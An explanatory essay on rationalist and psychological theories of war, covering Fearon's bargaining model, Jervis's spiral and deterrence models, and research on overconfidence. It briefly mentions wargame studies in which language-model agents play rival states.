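# Misperception and cognitive bias theories of war, and whether language-model agents show similar biases

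## Why is war a puzzle, and what did rationalist models set aside?

Theories of the causes of war differ in how much weight they give to error. Psychological theories hold that leaders fight partly because they see hostility that is not there or overestimate how easily they will win. Rationalist models are meant to explain why leaders would sometimes fight even if they made no such errors. The leaders in these models hold consistent beliefs, revise them correctly as evidence comes in and choose whatever best serves their goals. Both kinds of theory were developed with human governments in mind. More recently, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states to test, among other things, whether software trained on human writing misjudges its opponents as human leaders do. Research programmes on preventing conflict between AI systems have built on the rationalist models.

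Those models take their central question from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why wars recur despite the deaths and debts they cause. Suppose a war ends with a border fifty miles further east. Both sides would have done better to move the border without fighting, since they would have had the same result without the deaths and debts. This holds even for a war that both governments wanted and thought worth fighting. Historians had tended to treat such wars as easy to explain and to puzzle instead over wars that nobody intended. Fearon's reply is that even a war both sides want brings losses, and two sides that can foresee those losses have a reason to look for a deal that avoids them.

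A common explanation for war at the time was that no world government stops states from fighting. Fearon accepts that this matters, but it doesn't explain why two states would fight when a settlement would suit both of them better.

### The bargaining range

An example close to one of Fearon's own shows why such a settlement should exist. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100, say a province and its revenues. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war costs each side 10 whoever wins. A's expected gain from fighting is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and B's is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. So A should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B should accept any that gives it more than 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better than war for both sides, and these splits make up the bargaining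 range.

The range is 20 wide, the sum of the two costs. More generally, scale the prize to 1, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so if neither side minds risk, both prefer any settlement that gives A between p − a and p + b. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) reaches the same conclusion by adding up the least that each side will accept. The total is 1 − (a + b), which is less than the whole prize whenever war has any cost, so some of the prize is left to share.

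This result doesn't depend on who holds what today. If A already held 80 of the 100, B would rather fight for an expected 30 than keep its 20. But A would rather give up a little more than 10 than fight for an expected 50, so the border should move and the peace should hold. Even a side that is certain to lose has something to bargain with. If A were sure to win, war would still bring it only 90, so it could leave B a few points and do better than by fighting.

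Fearon's argument rests on three assumptions. First, both sides understand that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. If both are too optimistic, they may not see the bargaining range. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake. This excludes leaders who would rather stake everything on a coin toss than accept half, though Fearon doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception. Third, the prize can be divided into shares of any size.

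### How rational states can miss a deal

If the bargaining range always exists, something must keep states that go to war from finding it or from agreeing to a settlement within it. Fearon argues that there are essentially two explanations for this when states are fully rational.

One is private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its opponent doesn't, combined with a motive to lie about it. In the earlier example, A might not know how much a war would hurt B. B's cost may be 10, as before, or it may be 30, in which case B expects only 10 from fighting and would let A have almost 90. If A demands just under 70, it gets peace for certain. If A demands just under 90, a high-cost B accepts, but a low-cost B fights, and the war is worth 50 to A. Once A thinks B is more likely than not to have the high cost, the larger demand gets A more on average. A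 then knowingly risks war, and war may follow even though A made no error in reasoning.

A learns nothing by asking B its costs, because a B with costs of 30 would gain about 20 by claiming costs of 10. Fearon's historical case is July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government would not stand for military action against Serbia. The German government gave the warning little weight. Three days earlier Jagow, the German secretary of state, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a Russia that meant to back down would have had reason to bluster. To be believed, a state has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but such steps themselves risk war.

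The other candidate is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides like fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon's most developed case is a shift in power. Suppose the province yields 100 a year for ten years, the winner of a war keeps it for the remaining years, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.9 after the first year. If B fights at once, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If B waits, A can give it at most the full 100 from the first year. From the second year on, fighting would bring B only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80, and a stronger A has no reason to leave it more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most 180, so B attacks.

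Yet a steady split of 60 to 40 over the ten years would give A 600 and B 400, compared with 590 and 390 from an immediate war. Both would sign such a deal if someone could make A keep it. Neither side hides or misjudges anything. Fearon stresses that B fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears invasion. Large advantages to striking first can prevent a deal in a similar way, and so can territory that makes its owner stronger.

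Fearon also grants that a stake may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds this explanation for war less convincing because one state can usually compensate the other with money or concessions on another issue.

### What Fearon put aside

Fearon chose to study leaders who make no errors of reasoning, and he says so on the first page of his article, where he sorts explanations of war into three types. Leaders may be irrational, with biases that make them neglect the costs of war or misunderstand how their actions will bring it about. Leaders may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Or rational leaders who weigh the costs may end up fighting anyway. The article covers only this third type.

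Leaders who do not suffer a war's losses can choose to fight without making any error. Fearon calls such mechanisms "very important empirically" in a footnote but leaves them to others. In the example, if A's ruler personally loses nothing in a war, the least the ruler will accept rises from 50 to 60, which still leaves room for a deal below 70. If the ruler also gains something worth more than 10 from fighting, perhaps a better chance of staying in office, no split satisfies both sides. In the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, the economist Christopher Blattman restores such leaders to the list of causes, using Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine as the example.

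Fearon accepts that biases matter, although readers sometimes take his article to have shown that they matter little. In its conclusion, he writes that he is not calling explanations based on irrationality "less empirically relevant", and adds, "Doubtless they are important". He argues that rationalist explanations must be worked out first, because until someone has explained what would make error-free states fight, nobody can tell how much of a given war to attribute to error.

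Fearon also defines rationality very narrowly. Two general staffs with exactly the same information might disagree about who would win, even if neither is vain or fearful, because war is complicated and they analyse it differently. Fearon doesn't count this as a rationalist explanation, since fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. He calls it bounded rationality, the result of limited powers of reasoning, and suspects that it may matter more than secrets do. If secrets about military strength were often decisive, a government that met unexpected firmness should conclude that its opponent was stronger than it had thought, and lower its estimate of its own chances of winning. Fearon knew of no clear instance of leaders doing this in any crisis, although they very often revised their view of an opponent's willingness to fight.

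The article is thus not evidence against psychological theories, but it sets a higher standard than they had usually met. Showing that a leader was wrong does not by itself explain a war, because the two sides may still have had room for a deal. If B in the example puts its own chances at 0.45 when they are really 0.4, it will hold out for 35 instead of 30, but both sides will still prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 65 to fighting. A bias explains a war only if it is large enough, or of the right kind, to keep the two sides from agreeing on any such split.

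### Mistakes, biases and hostile goals

In *War and Misperception* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis defines "misperception" broadly to include wrong inferences, miscalculations of a policy's consequences, and misjudgements of how others will react to it. A government can misperceive an opponent's strength as well as its intentions, and it can err in either direction. The definition doesn't specify why the government erred. Even under this broad definition, a war need not involve misperception, since a state may knowingly fight against poor odds if it thinks the alternative is worse.

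Some misperceptions come from reasonable judgments. If B turned out to have low costs, A's demand for 90 was a mistake, but it was a reasonable gamble given what A knew. Jervis points out that a statesman who gives something nine chances in ten is not shown to be wrong when it fails to happen once. A correct belief, likewise, is not always better reasoned. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, judged soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could in order to overturn the existing order. He was right, but Jervis doubts that he had reasoned better, or had more evidence, than the officials who disagreed with him. Judging whether a belief was reasonable therefore takes different evidence from judging whether it was true.

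A cognitive bias is an error that leans in a predictable direction. Detecting one requires collecting many judgements and checking whether the errors cancel out or fall mostly on one side. Blattman makes the same distinction in an interview with Thought Economics, where he says that people approach uncertainty "in an unbiased way" and misperception in a biased one. He uses "misperception" only for the biased kind, which is narrower than Jervis's usage. The broader sense has a practical advantage, because researchers can often establish that a belief was false long before they can tell whether errors of that kind are biased.

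A hostile goal is something else again, and from outside it can look very much like a misunderstanding. Through the 1930s the United States and Japan answered each other's moves with more and more threatening ones, up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. That resembles the spiral model, in which two sides that mainly want security take each other's defensive steps for aggression. Jervis thinks the label is wrong here. Japan would sooner risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, the United States would sooner fight than let Japan have it, and the exchange of threats "largely revealed rather than created the incompatibility of goals". Better information about each other would not have removed the quarrel. (Fearon would still ask why the two governments found no settlement short of war, and "incompatible goals" does not answer him.)

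The same care is necessary when the decision-maker is software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. In a language-model agent, the choices are made by a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, after someone has given it a role, a goal and a set of possible actions. In simulated crises, or wargames, such agents play rival states over several turns. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, gave each of eight "nation agents" a history, national aims and 27 possible actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models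 play the leaders of two nuclear powers and made each one forecast its opponent's next move before choosing its own, so the record shows wrong forecasts separately from violent choices.

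## How do states come to see more hostility than there is?

In the spiral model, one of two rival governments arms to protect itself. The other takes this as preparation for an attack and arms too, which the first then sees as proof that it was right to worry. Writers on the Cold War popularized the idea, and its best-known treatment is Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Van Evera complains in *Three Types of Spirals* that even Jervis's book never spelled out what a spiral consists of.

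### How a spiral builds

In the autumn of 1950, during the Korean War, American troops were advancing towards the Yalu River, Korea's border with China. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, said there was no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. As Jervis recounts in his 1988 article, American leaders still believed after China intervened that they had given it no cause for alarm, so they concluded that only unremitting hostility to the United States could explain the intervention.

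Acheson's mistake is common. People who are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that others can see them. This is one of fourteen hypotheses that Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, drew from psychology and diplomatic history. A government that makes this assumption will also see little risk in arming. Richard Perle, then a Senate aide, once argued that Americans in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up their arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, the weapons would be needed, and if they were not, only money would be lost. Perle left out the possibility that the buildup would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union.

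A government has to infer another state's intentions from ambiguous evidence, and it tends to fit that evidence to what it already believes. Jervis expects this tendency to be strongest when the evidence is unclear and the belief is firm. For at least ten years after the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, most European statesmen thought Bismarck had aggressive plans, although his main goal by then was to preserve the existing order. The manoeuvres he used to keep the peace looked much like those he had used to prepare for war.

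Governments also see more planning in a rival's conduct than there is. They know about the quarrels, misunderstandings and disobeyed orders behind their own policies, but they see only the results of a rival's. When Germany and the United States tried to settle a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s, both countries' agents there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy.

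Governments can also misjudge why a rival reacts as it does. They tend to take credit when another state does something they welcome and to blame its motives when it does something they don't. They explain their own arming by the danger they face and the other side's arming by its character, as the Americans did in 1950.

A state that wrongly thinks its weapons frighten nobody can overestimate a rival's hostility even if it applies the rules of probability correctly. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B is aggressive. A arms, and B arms in reply. If B would arm with probability 0.9 whether it was aggressive or only frightened, its reply is not evidence of aggression, and A's estimate should stay at 50 per cent. But suppose A believes that a peaceful B would have no reason to be afraid, and would arm with a probability of only 0.3. A then thinks an aggressive B is three times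 as likely to arm as a peaceful one, so B's reply raises A's estimate to 75 per cent. A second round raises it to 90 per cent.

Friendly behaviour attracts less attention than threats do, so it may not bring the estimate of hostility back down. American statesmen drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War, or from its willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. Statesmen even interpret some cooperative acts as signs of hostility. Jervis gives the example of John Foster Dulles, Acheson's successor, who saw threatening motives behind Khrushchev's arms cuts in the mid-1950s.

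Fitting evidence to a theory can be rational. Nobody could make sense of diplomatic reports without some prior view of who was sending them and why, and a government that changed its mind with every dispatch would do badly. Jervis points out that Churchill did this as much as Chamberlain, and was right about Hitler. The mistake is to forget that the same evidence may fit another theory equally well. In 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took their course as confirmation. But the course was equally consistent with an invasion of Norway, which followed.

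All these errors could make a rival look either friendlier or more hostile than it is. But Jervis thinks they more often exaggerate hostility, because he finds more cases of statesmen wrongly fearing a plot than of statesmen wrongly trusting an aggressor. He offers several reasons, including that some officials see suspicion as their job and that treating a state as hostile feels safer when its intentions are unclear. The claim is plausible, but it rests on his reading of history rather than on a representative sample of judgements. As Jervis warns, scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships, so nobody knows how accurately governments that get along judge each other's intentions.

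### Fear without error, and errors of the opposite kind

Two states can also frighten each other without misreading anything. This can happen because of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state more secure make others less secure. A state may know that its new weapons threaten a neighbour and will provoke a response, but buy them anyway because it sees no other way to be safe. The neighbour then responds as expected. Van Evera calls this a tragedy and keeps the term "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds, which he regards as blunders.

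He describes two such blunders. A government may wrongly believe that threats make others give in, and when its threats are defied, decide that they were too mild and make stronger ones. Or it may misunderstand what the other side needs, as the Americans did at the Yalu, and harm it unintentionally. A better understanding of Chinese fears might have changed American policy in 1950, but better understanding would do little for two states that already understand each other well and still cannot both be safe.

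Scholars disagree about how much rivalry the security dilemma produces by itself. Offence-defence theorists think the dilemma varies in severity and is worst when attacking is easier than defending or when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete as a result. If he is right, much of the arming that seems to result from misperception would have happened anyway. But a government under constant pressure to compete can still overestimate its rival's hostility and arm more than that pressure requires.

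In the deterrence model, states make the opposite errors. War comes because an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight. Its opponents may encourage this mistake by underestimating the aggressor and offering compromises that it takes for weakness. Jervis calls this the World War II model. The appeasers misread Hitler, and in the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Yet Jervis does not think these errors caused the war. If both sides had read each other correctly, neither would have made the concessions that peace required, and Britain and France would have fought earlier and on better terms.

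### Why the two models give opposite advice

If a rival is arming out of fear, reassurance may calm it, while threats make it more afraid. But reassuring a rival that is arming to expand encourages it to try. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) describes deterrence as the standard policy towards a greedy state, but there is no similarly simple policy for an insecure one.

This difference was central to the Cold War debate about nuclear missiles. One danger was that each side might strike first because it feared that the other was about to. On that view, the United States should have wanted Soviet missiles to be hard to hit, because both sides are safer if neither can destroy the other's missiles in a surprise attack. The other danger was that the Soviet Union might doubt American threats to defend Western Europe. Those threats would be easier to believe if the United States could protect its own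 cities by destroying Soviet missiles, so on that view it should have wanted those missiles to be easy to hit. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, observes that the strategist Thomas Schelling stressed reassurance when he wrote about arms control and the danger of looking weak when he wrote about deterrence.

The two models can both be right, because each describes a different kind of opponent. Jervis argued in 1968 that their supporters fundamentally disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. That is hard to settle, because a frightened state and an aggressive one can both be expected to build up arms.

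A government that can't tell whether its rival is aggressive or frightened has to weigh the risk of provoking an arms race against the risk of being exploited. Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B is aggressive. If A stands firm and B was only frightened, the resulting arms race loses A 20. If A is conciliatory and B was aggressive, A loses 80. Standing firm then has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14, and conciliation one of 0.3 × 80 = 24, so A should stand firm even though it thinks B is probably peaceful. But if B is peaceful and reasons in the same way, both will end up in an arms race that neither wanted. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has built a formal model of how rational states can come to mistrust each other. Harsh behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a government has overestimated its rival's hostility, because it may have estimated the odds correctly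 and been more afraid of one mistake than of the other.

Governments have tried to resolve uncertainty about a rival's intentions by asking. The British often discussed asking Hitler about his, and the United States did ask Stalin soon after the Second World War. Reading the rival's private messages would be better. One historian of the Eastern crisis of the 1870s thought that the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet. But if Russia had known that the British could read its telegrams, it could have used them to deceive the British. Jervis instead recommends a policy that will not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival is wrong, one that combines threats to resist attack with credible promises. He admits that neither officials nor scholars have fully worked out how to do this.

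### Was 1914 a spiral?

Jervis also calls the spiral model the World War I model, and the case begins with the rivalry between Britain and Germany. In a 1907 memorandum, Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office argued that Germany threatened British security and should be contained. Thomas Sanderson, a former head of the office, replied that to a foreigner reading the British press the empire must look like "some huge giant sprawling all over the globe", with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without hearing a scream. Few of his countrymen could believe that others saw them this way. Van Evera argues that Kaiser Wilhelm II failed to understand that Britain considered it vital to prevent any single state from dominating the continent.

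This was a spiral only if Crowe was wrong about Germany. In 1968 Jervis wrote that the Foreign Office's permanent officials had overestimated German aggressiveness in the years before the First World War. Twenty years later he thought it impossible to say whether the British view of Germany had been correct, and doubted that a more favorable view would have changed much. Even if Germany did not seek domination, it was powerful and restless, and Britain could not safely let it win another European war.

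Researchers at Stanford University, including Ole Holsti, Robert North and Richard Brody, tried to settle such questions by measurement. The three reasoned that heads of state, like other people, know the social world only through their own nervous systems, so explaining their decisions requires knowing what they perceived. The group studied documents that passed within and between governments in the six weeks before the First World War. They used content analysis, in which coders pick out statements of a given kind and rate their intensity, and compared the hostility that leaders perceived with what the other side was doing. They reported that the leaders of Germany and Austria-Hungary overrated the violence of their opponents' actions, while those of Britain, France and Russia tended to underrate it. These findings support at most half of the spiral model, in which both sides exaggerate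 the other's hostility.

Holsti (1965), in *The 1914 Case*, used such documents to examine how leaders under stress saw the choices open to their own nation, its allies and its adversaries. They tended to see few choices for themselves and many for their adversaries. This is the habit of explaining one's own acts by circumstance and other people's by character. It matters in a crisis because a government that thinks its rival is free to stop will read every further step as deliberate. McClure, Zinnes and Zinnes (1967), in *Hostility in Diplomatic Communications*, proposed a mathematical model of the messages that six countries exchanged in the last 38 days. In the model, the hostility a leader perceives depends only on what that leader perceived just before and on the hostile messages that have just arrived. Such a model can describe how hostility reinforces itself, but it can't show whether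 leaders perceived more hostility than there was.

Jervis dismissed the early content analyses because he thought turning the documents into numbers in this way did not accurately measure perceptions or intentions. Diplomats write to persuade as well as to inform, and a dispatch that describes a hostile neighbour may be accurate. The records also have large gaps. The head of Serbian military intelligence, a key figure in the plot to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, regularly burned his papers, and much remains unknown about what Austro-Hungarian and German officials first said to each other after the murder.

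A later study, *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter 2003), offers a better test because it compares reports with the statements they describe. It examined how British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 reported what each side had said. The reports exaggerated the language of power in the other side's statements and toned it down in their own side's, and the gap widened as the crisis went on. This is evidence of distortion and not just of hostility. Winter contrasts 1914 with American and Soviet newspapers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully, but two crises are too few to show that the distortion helped to cause the war.

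Historians still disagree about whether the powers in 1914 misjudged each other's aims. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders wanted to expand and knowingly risked a general war, which would make 1914 a failure of deterrence. Ernest May, whom Jervis cites, thought that governments had judged each other's intentions better than each other's military strength. Germany wrongly expected Britain to stay neutral, but Jervis suspects that Germany would have gone to war anyway, partly because its leaders believed that their position would worsen with time. He concludes that misperception caused the war in at least one sense, since the leaders would probably have made concessions if they had known that it would last four years. The spiral model doesn't cover that mistake, however, because it concerns misjudgments of what the other side wants.

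### The 1983 war scare

In November 1983, when relations with Moscow were very bad, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Many accounts describe what followed as a spiral that almost ended in nuclear war. In a typical account, Current Affairs' *What Everyone Should Know About the ‘Security Dilemma’* (2024) says that Soviet leaders feared President Reagan might be preparing an attack and mistook the exercise for the start of one, "leading to near catastrophe".

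It is less clear that they did. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, but sceptical historians reply that these measures were limited and that no known record shows that leaders in Moscow expected an attack that week. Soviet intelligence officers had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise nuclear strike, which is better evidence of misplaced fear than anything that happened during the exercise. Even that order is ambiguous, because a cautious government might give it without thinking an attack likely. The episode fits the spiral model, but it doesn't establish that misreading brought the two sides close to war.

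### Do people see that their own side looks threatening?

Experiments can test parts of the model that archives leave uncertain. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They looked for what they call security-dilemma thinking, which includes the error that defines a spiral: each side acts for defensive reasons and fails to realise how the other perceives it. They found evidence consistent with this pattern in both countries, and more strongly among Chinese respondents.

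They also tested the obvious remedy, asking people to look at the situation from the other side's point of view. This changed the policies people preferred, but often towards escalation. According to Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, the effect depended on what people already believed about the adversary. Someone sure that the other country is hostile may imagine hostile plans when they put themselves in its place. Abbe (2026), in a monograph for American policymakers, likewise warns that perspective-taking between the two countries can make conflict worse.

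Landau-Wells's own experiment suggests why the exercise so often fails. It had 839 American participants and dealt with climate change and illegal immigration, not states. Half of them rated how much they feared each of nine kinds of harm from one of these issues. The others estimated what people worried about the issue feared. Their estimates were better than chance only if they also thought the issue dangerous, although the rest seem to have tried. Thinking first about the worried people's emotions did not help significantly. A government that considers itself harmless is in much the same position, since it has to explain a fear it thinks is baseless.

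Reminders have not worked well either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider things that scholars expect to ease the security dilemma, such as trade ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and the fact that each side fears the other. The prompts did not readily reduce people's sense of threat. A survey prompt is a weak treatment compared with years of diplomacy, so the result is stronger evidence against quick fixes than against reassurance in general.

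These surveys cover ordinary citizens, who do not decide on wars, though leaders may differ from them less than it seems. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public in 2022 and found that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. A harder problem is that nobody knows how hostile China and the United States really are, so an experiment can show that people feel threatened without showing that they overestimate the threat. Simulated crises between language models can avoid this problem because researchers write both sides' aims themselves.

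Other experiments may help explain why the errors might lean towards hostility. Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* finds that a sense of their own state's power makes people see more threats, although weak states might be expected to be the most fearful. The apparent reason is that feeling powerful makes people rely more on gut feeling. Brian Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer make a related argument in *Shooting from the Hip*, using an experiment on time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large body of text from American Cold War policymakers and a case study of Reagan. Intuitive thinking was associated with retaliation and a belief in standing firm, while careful analysis was associated with diplomacy. Leaders may therefore turn to deterrence when a crisis gives them little time to think, even if the opponent is only frightened.

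## Which other biases push leaders towards war?

A government that reads its rival's aims correctly may still fight because it misjudges who would win. The central argument of the historian Geoffrey Blainey's *The Causes of War* (1973) is that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and end once the fighting has settled the question. Dominic Johnson, in *Overconfidence and War* (2004), traced such disagreements to a general human tendency to overrate oneself. Other scholars have studied how leaders come to believe what they need to believe, and how they react when facing a loss.

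### How optimism closes the bargaining range

In the earlier example, A and B disputed a prize of 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 10. Any split that gave A between 50 and 70 was better for both than fighting. Now suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.75, while B thinks A's chance is 0.5. A expects 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65 from war and won't accept less. B expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so it will let A have at most 60. No split satisfies both, so they fight. The true odds and costs haven't changed, so a split of 60 to 40 would still have left each side 10 better off than war.

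More generally, let a and b be the costs of war to A and B, as shares of the prize. If A puts its own chance of winning at p, and B puts A's chance at q, then A demands at least p − a of the prize and B concedes at most q + b. No deal exists when the gap between the two estimates, p − q, is greater than the combined costs of war, a + b. In the example, the gap is 0.25 and the combined costs are 0.20.

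Two sides are mutually optimistic when their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, as 0.75 and 0.5 do. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, write that wars generally occur when this happens. By the condition above, however, mutual optimism prevents a deal only if it is large compared with the expected costs. If A put its chance at 0.65 and B put its own at 0.45, the estimates would add up to 1.1, but both would still accept any split that gave A between 55 and 65. When leaders expect a short, low-cost war, much less optimism is enough to prevent a deal. If each side expected to lose only 4 instead of 10, the same estimates would leave no split that both would accept.

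An optimist can also avoid war if its opponent is pessimistic. Suppose B, too, believed that A would win with probability 0.75. The range would then run from 65 to 85, and A would get more than its strength warranted without having to fight. Two pessimists would have an even wider range than two accurate judges. Blainey's argument is about disagreement, so what matters is how far apart the two estimates are, and a bias towards optimism matters because it pushes them apart. (Whether two fully rational governments could go on disagreeing in this way is a separate question, which rationalist models have to answer.)

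### How optimistic are leaders?

Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that attacking Pearl Harbor meant war with the United States. But as Jervis recounts in *Deterrence and Perception*, many of them expected the Americans to fight only a limited war, fail to win it and accept Japanese control of East Asia. Hitler also foresaw that invading Poland would bring Britain and France into the war, but he thought they would probably give up once Poland had fallen. In both cases, the leaders' optimism was more about the enemy's willingness to keep fighting than about its military strength.

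Such examples can't show how common false optimism is, because historians who look for it in wars will miss equally optimistic governments whose crises ended peacefully. Statistics on who wins are also hard to interpret. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, cites a count of wars between states since 1816 in which the side that started the war lost 30 to 35 per cent of the time. Those losses need not mean that the states were overconfident, because states that correctly gave themselves a two-thirds chance of winning would also lose a third of their wars.

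Surveys of officials can test for bias more directly. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials attending advanced military education programmes. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and made 63,130 judgements in total. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 58 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

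This kind of overconfidence differs from false optimism, because an officer who is too sure that his side will lose is also overconfident. A second finding bears more directly on optimism. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 questions the sum averaged 110 per cent, perhaps because it is easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. Even without vanity, two governments that each ask their staffs "Will we win?" may therefore both get estimates that are too high.

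An excess of 10 points is half of what would close the range in the example, so a bias of this size would matter mainly when the expected losses from fighting were small relative to the prize. The comparison is loose because the officials were answering quickly, by intuition, and were not estimating their own country's chances in a war. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts working on the Middle East and found that the analysts had been underconfident. Careful professional analysis may therefore remove much of the bias, although leaders do not always wait for it or believe it.

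Psychologists have better evidence that people overrate themselves, but most of it comes from ordinary life. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which people who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 per cent or more, though only about a third of small businesses succeed. The tendency also seems to vary between cultures. One study found that Japanese participants were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians, which is a problem for any theory that attributes Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor to such optimism.

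In a wargame experiment published in 2006, Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested whether self-assessment was linked to aggression. About 200 people from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, not all of them students, played leaders of fictional countries. Before the game, each player predicted how they would rank against the others. In each of six rounds, players divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash, and chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. The researchers paid the players and told them to expect a bonus for winning, which did not require going to war.

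Kahneman and Renshon report that players were generally too optimistic and that those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially likely to be overconfident. This link was statistically significant only among men. The researchers didn't manipulate players' confidence, so a competitive temperament could have produced both the high self-ratings and the attacks. Players also predicted their rank among all the players, not their chance of beating a particular opponent, so the experiment doesn't test whether disagreement about the odds prevented a settlement.

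The same problem arises in a later experiment by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012), who asked people how they would respond to imaginary crises such as a hostage-taking or a coup. People who were more confident that their chosen policy would work tended to choose more aggressive policies. But people may become confident in a policy because they have chosen it. Leaders also have reason to display more confidence than they feel. "You can't fake it. You have to believe it," President George W. Bush said about Iraq in 2006, in a remark quoted at the start of the article.

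*Fortune Favours the Bold*, by Johnson, Nils Weidmann and Lars-Erik Cederman, offers a reason why false optimism might persist among governments even if it leads them into damaging wars. In their computer model of competing states, overconfident states came to predominate because they attacked more often and gained resources from their conquests. States that judged their chances accurately waited for an overwhelming advantage, and so passed up wars they would probably have won. This result depends on conquest making a state stronger. Where it doesn't, overconfident states would suffer the losses of frequent war without gaining strength from it.

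Levy makes a different objection to Blainey, that two governments can disagree completely about who would win and still not fight, because the stakes are too small or because economic pressure would achieve the same result at lower cost. The condition above accounts for small stakes, since it measures the costs of war as a share of the prize. But it treats war as the only alternative to a settlement, so it leaves out sanctions.

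### Believing what one needs to believe

Leaders are sometimes falsely optimistic because they have a strong reason to want a particular answer, though false optimism can also arise without any such wish. Richard Ned Lebow examined some two dozen crises in *Between Peace and War* (1981) and found that leaders who challenged another state's commitments often had little reason to expect it to back down. Many were under heavy domestic or strategic pressure and felt that they had to go ahead, so they convinced themselves that the challenge would succeed and discounted warnings that it wouldn't. Jervis, Lebow and Janice Gross Stein developed this argument in *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985).

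In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence so as to reach a conclusion they want or need. Jervis distinguishes it from innocent errors of reasoning, which people would correct if someone pointed them out. People may keep making a motivated error even after it is pointed out, because the error is useful to them.

One of Lebow's cases is the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina's military junta, led by General Leopoldo Galtieri, governed a country in deep recession with inflation above 100 per cent, and on 30 March the police broke up a large trade-union protest in Buenos Aires. Almost all Argentines wanted to recover the Falkland Islands, which Britain had held since 1833. The junta expected Britain to protest but not to fight for fewer than 2,000 islanders some 8,000 miles from London, and Britain's plan to withdraw its only naval patrol ship from the area was some evidence for this. But on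 the evening of 1 April, President Reagan told Galtieri by telephone that Britain would fight. Argentine troops landed the next morning. Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands by mid-June, and Galtieri lost power within days.

The junta's preparations suggest that it did not expect to fight, although it might have understood the danger and gambled anyway to stay in power. Argentina invaded before France had delivered most of the missile-carrying aircraft it had ordered, and it did not lengthen the runway at Port Stanley so that its fast jets could use it. A government that foresaw a war would have had good reason to wait for the aircraft and to extend the runway quickly.

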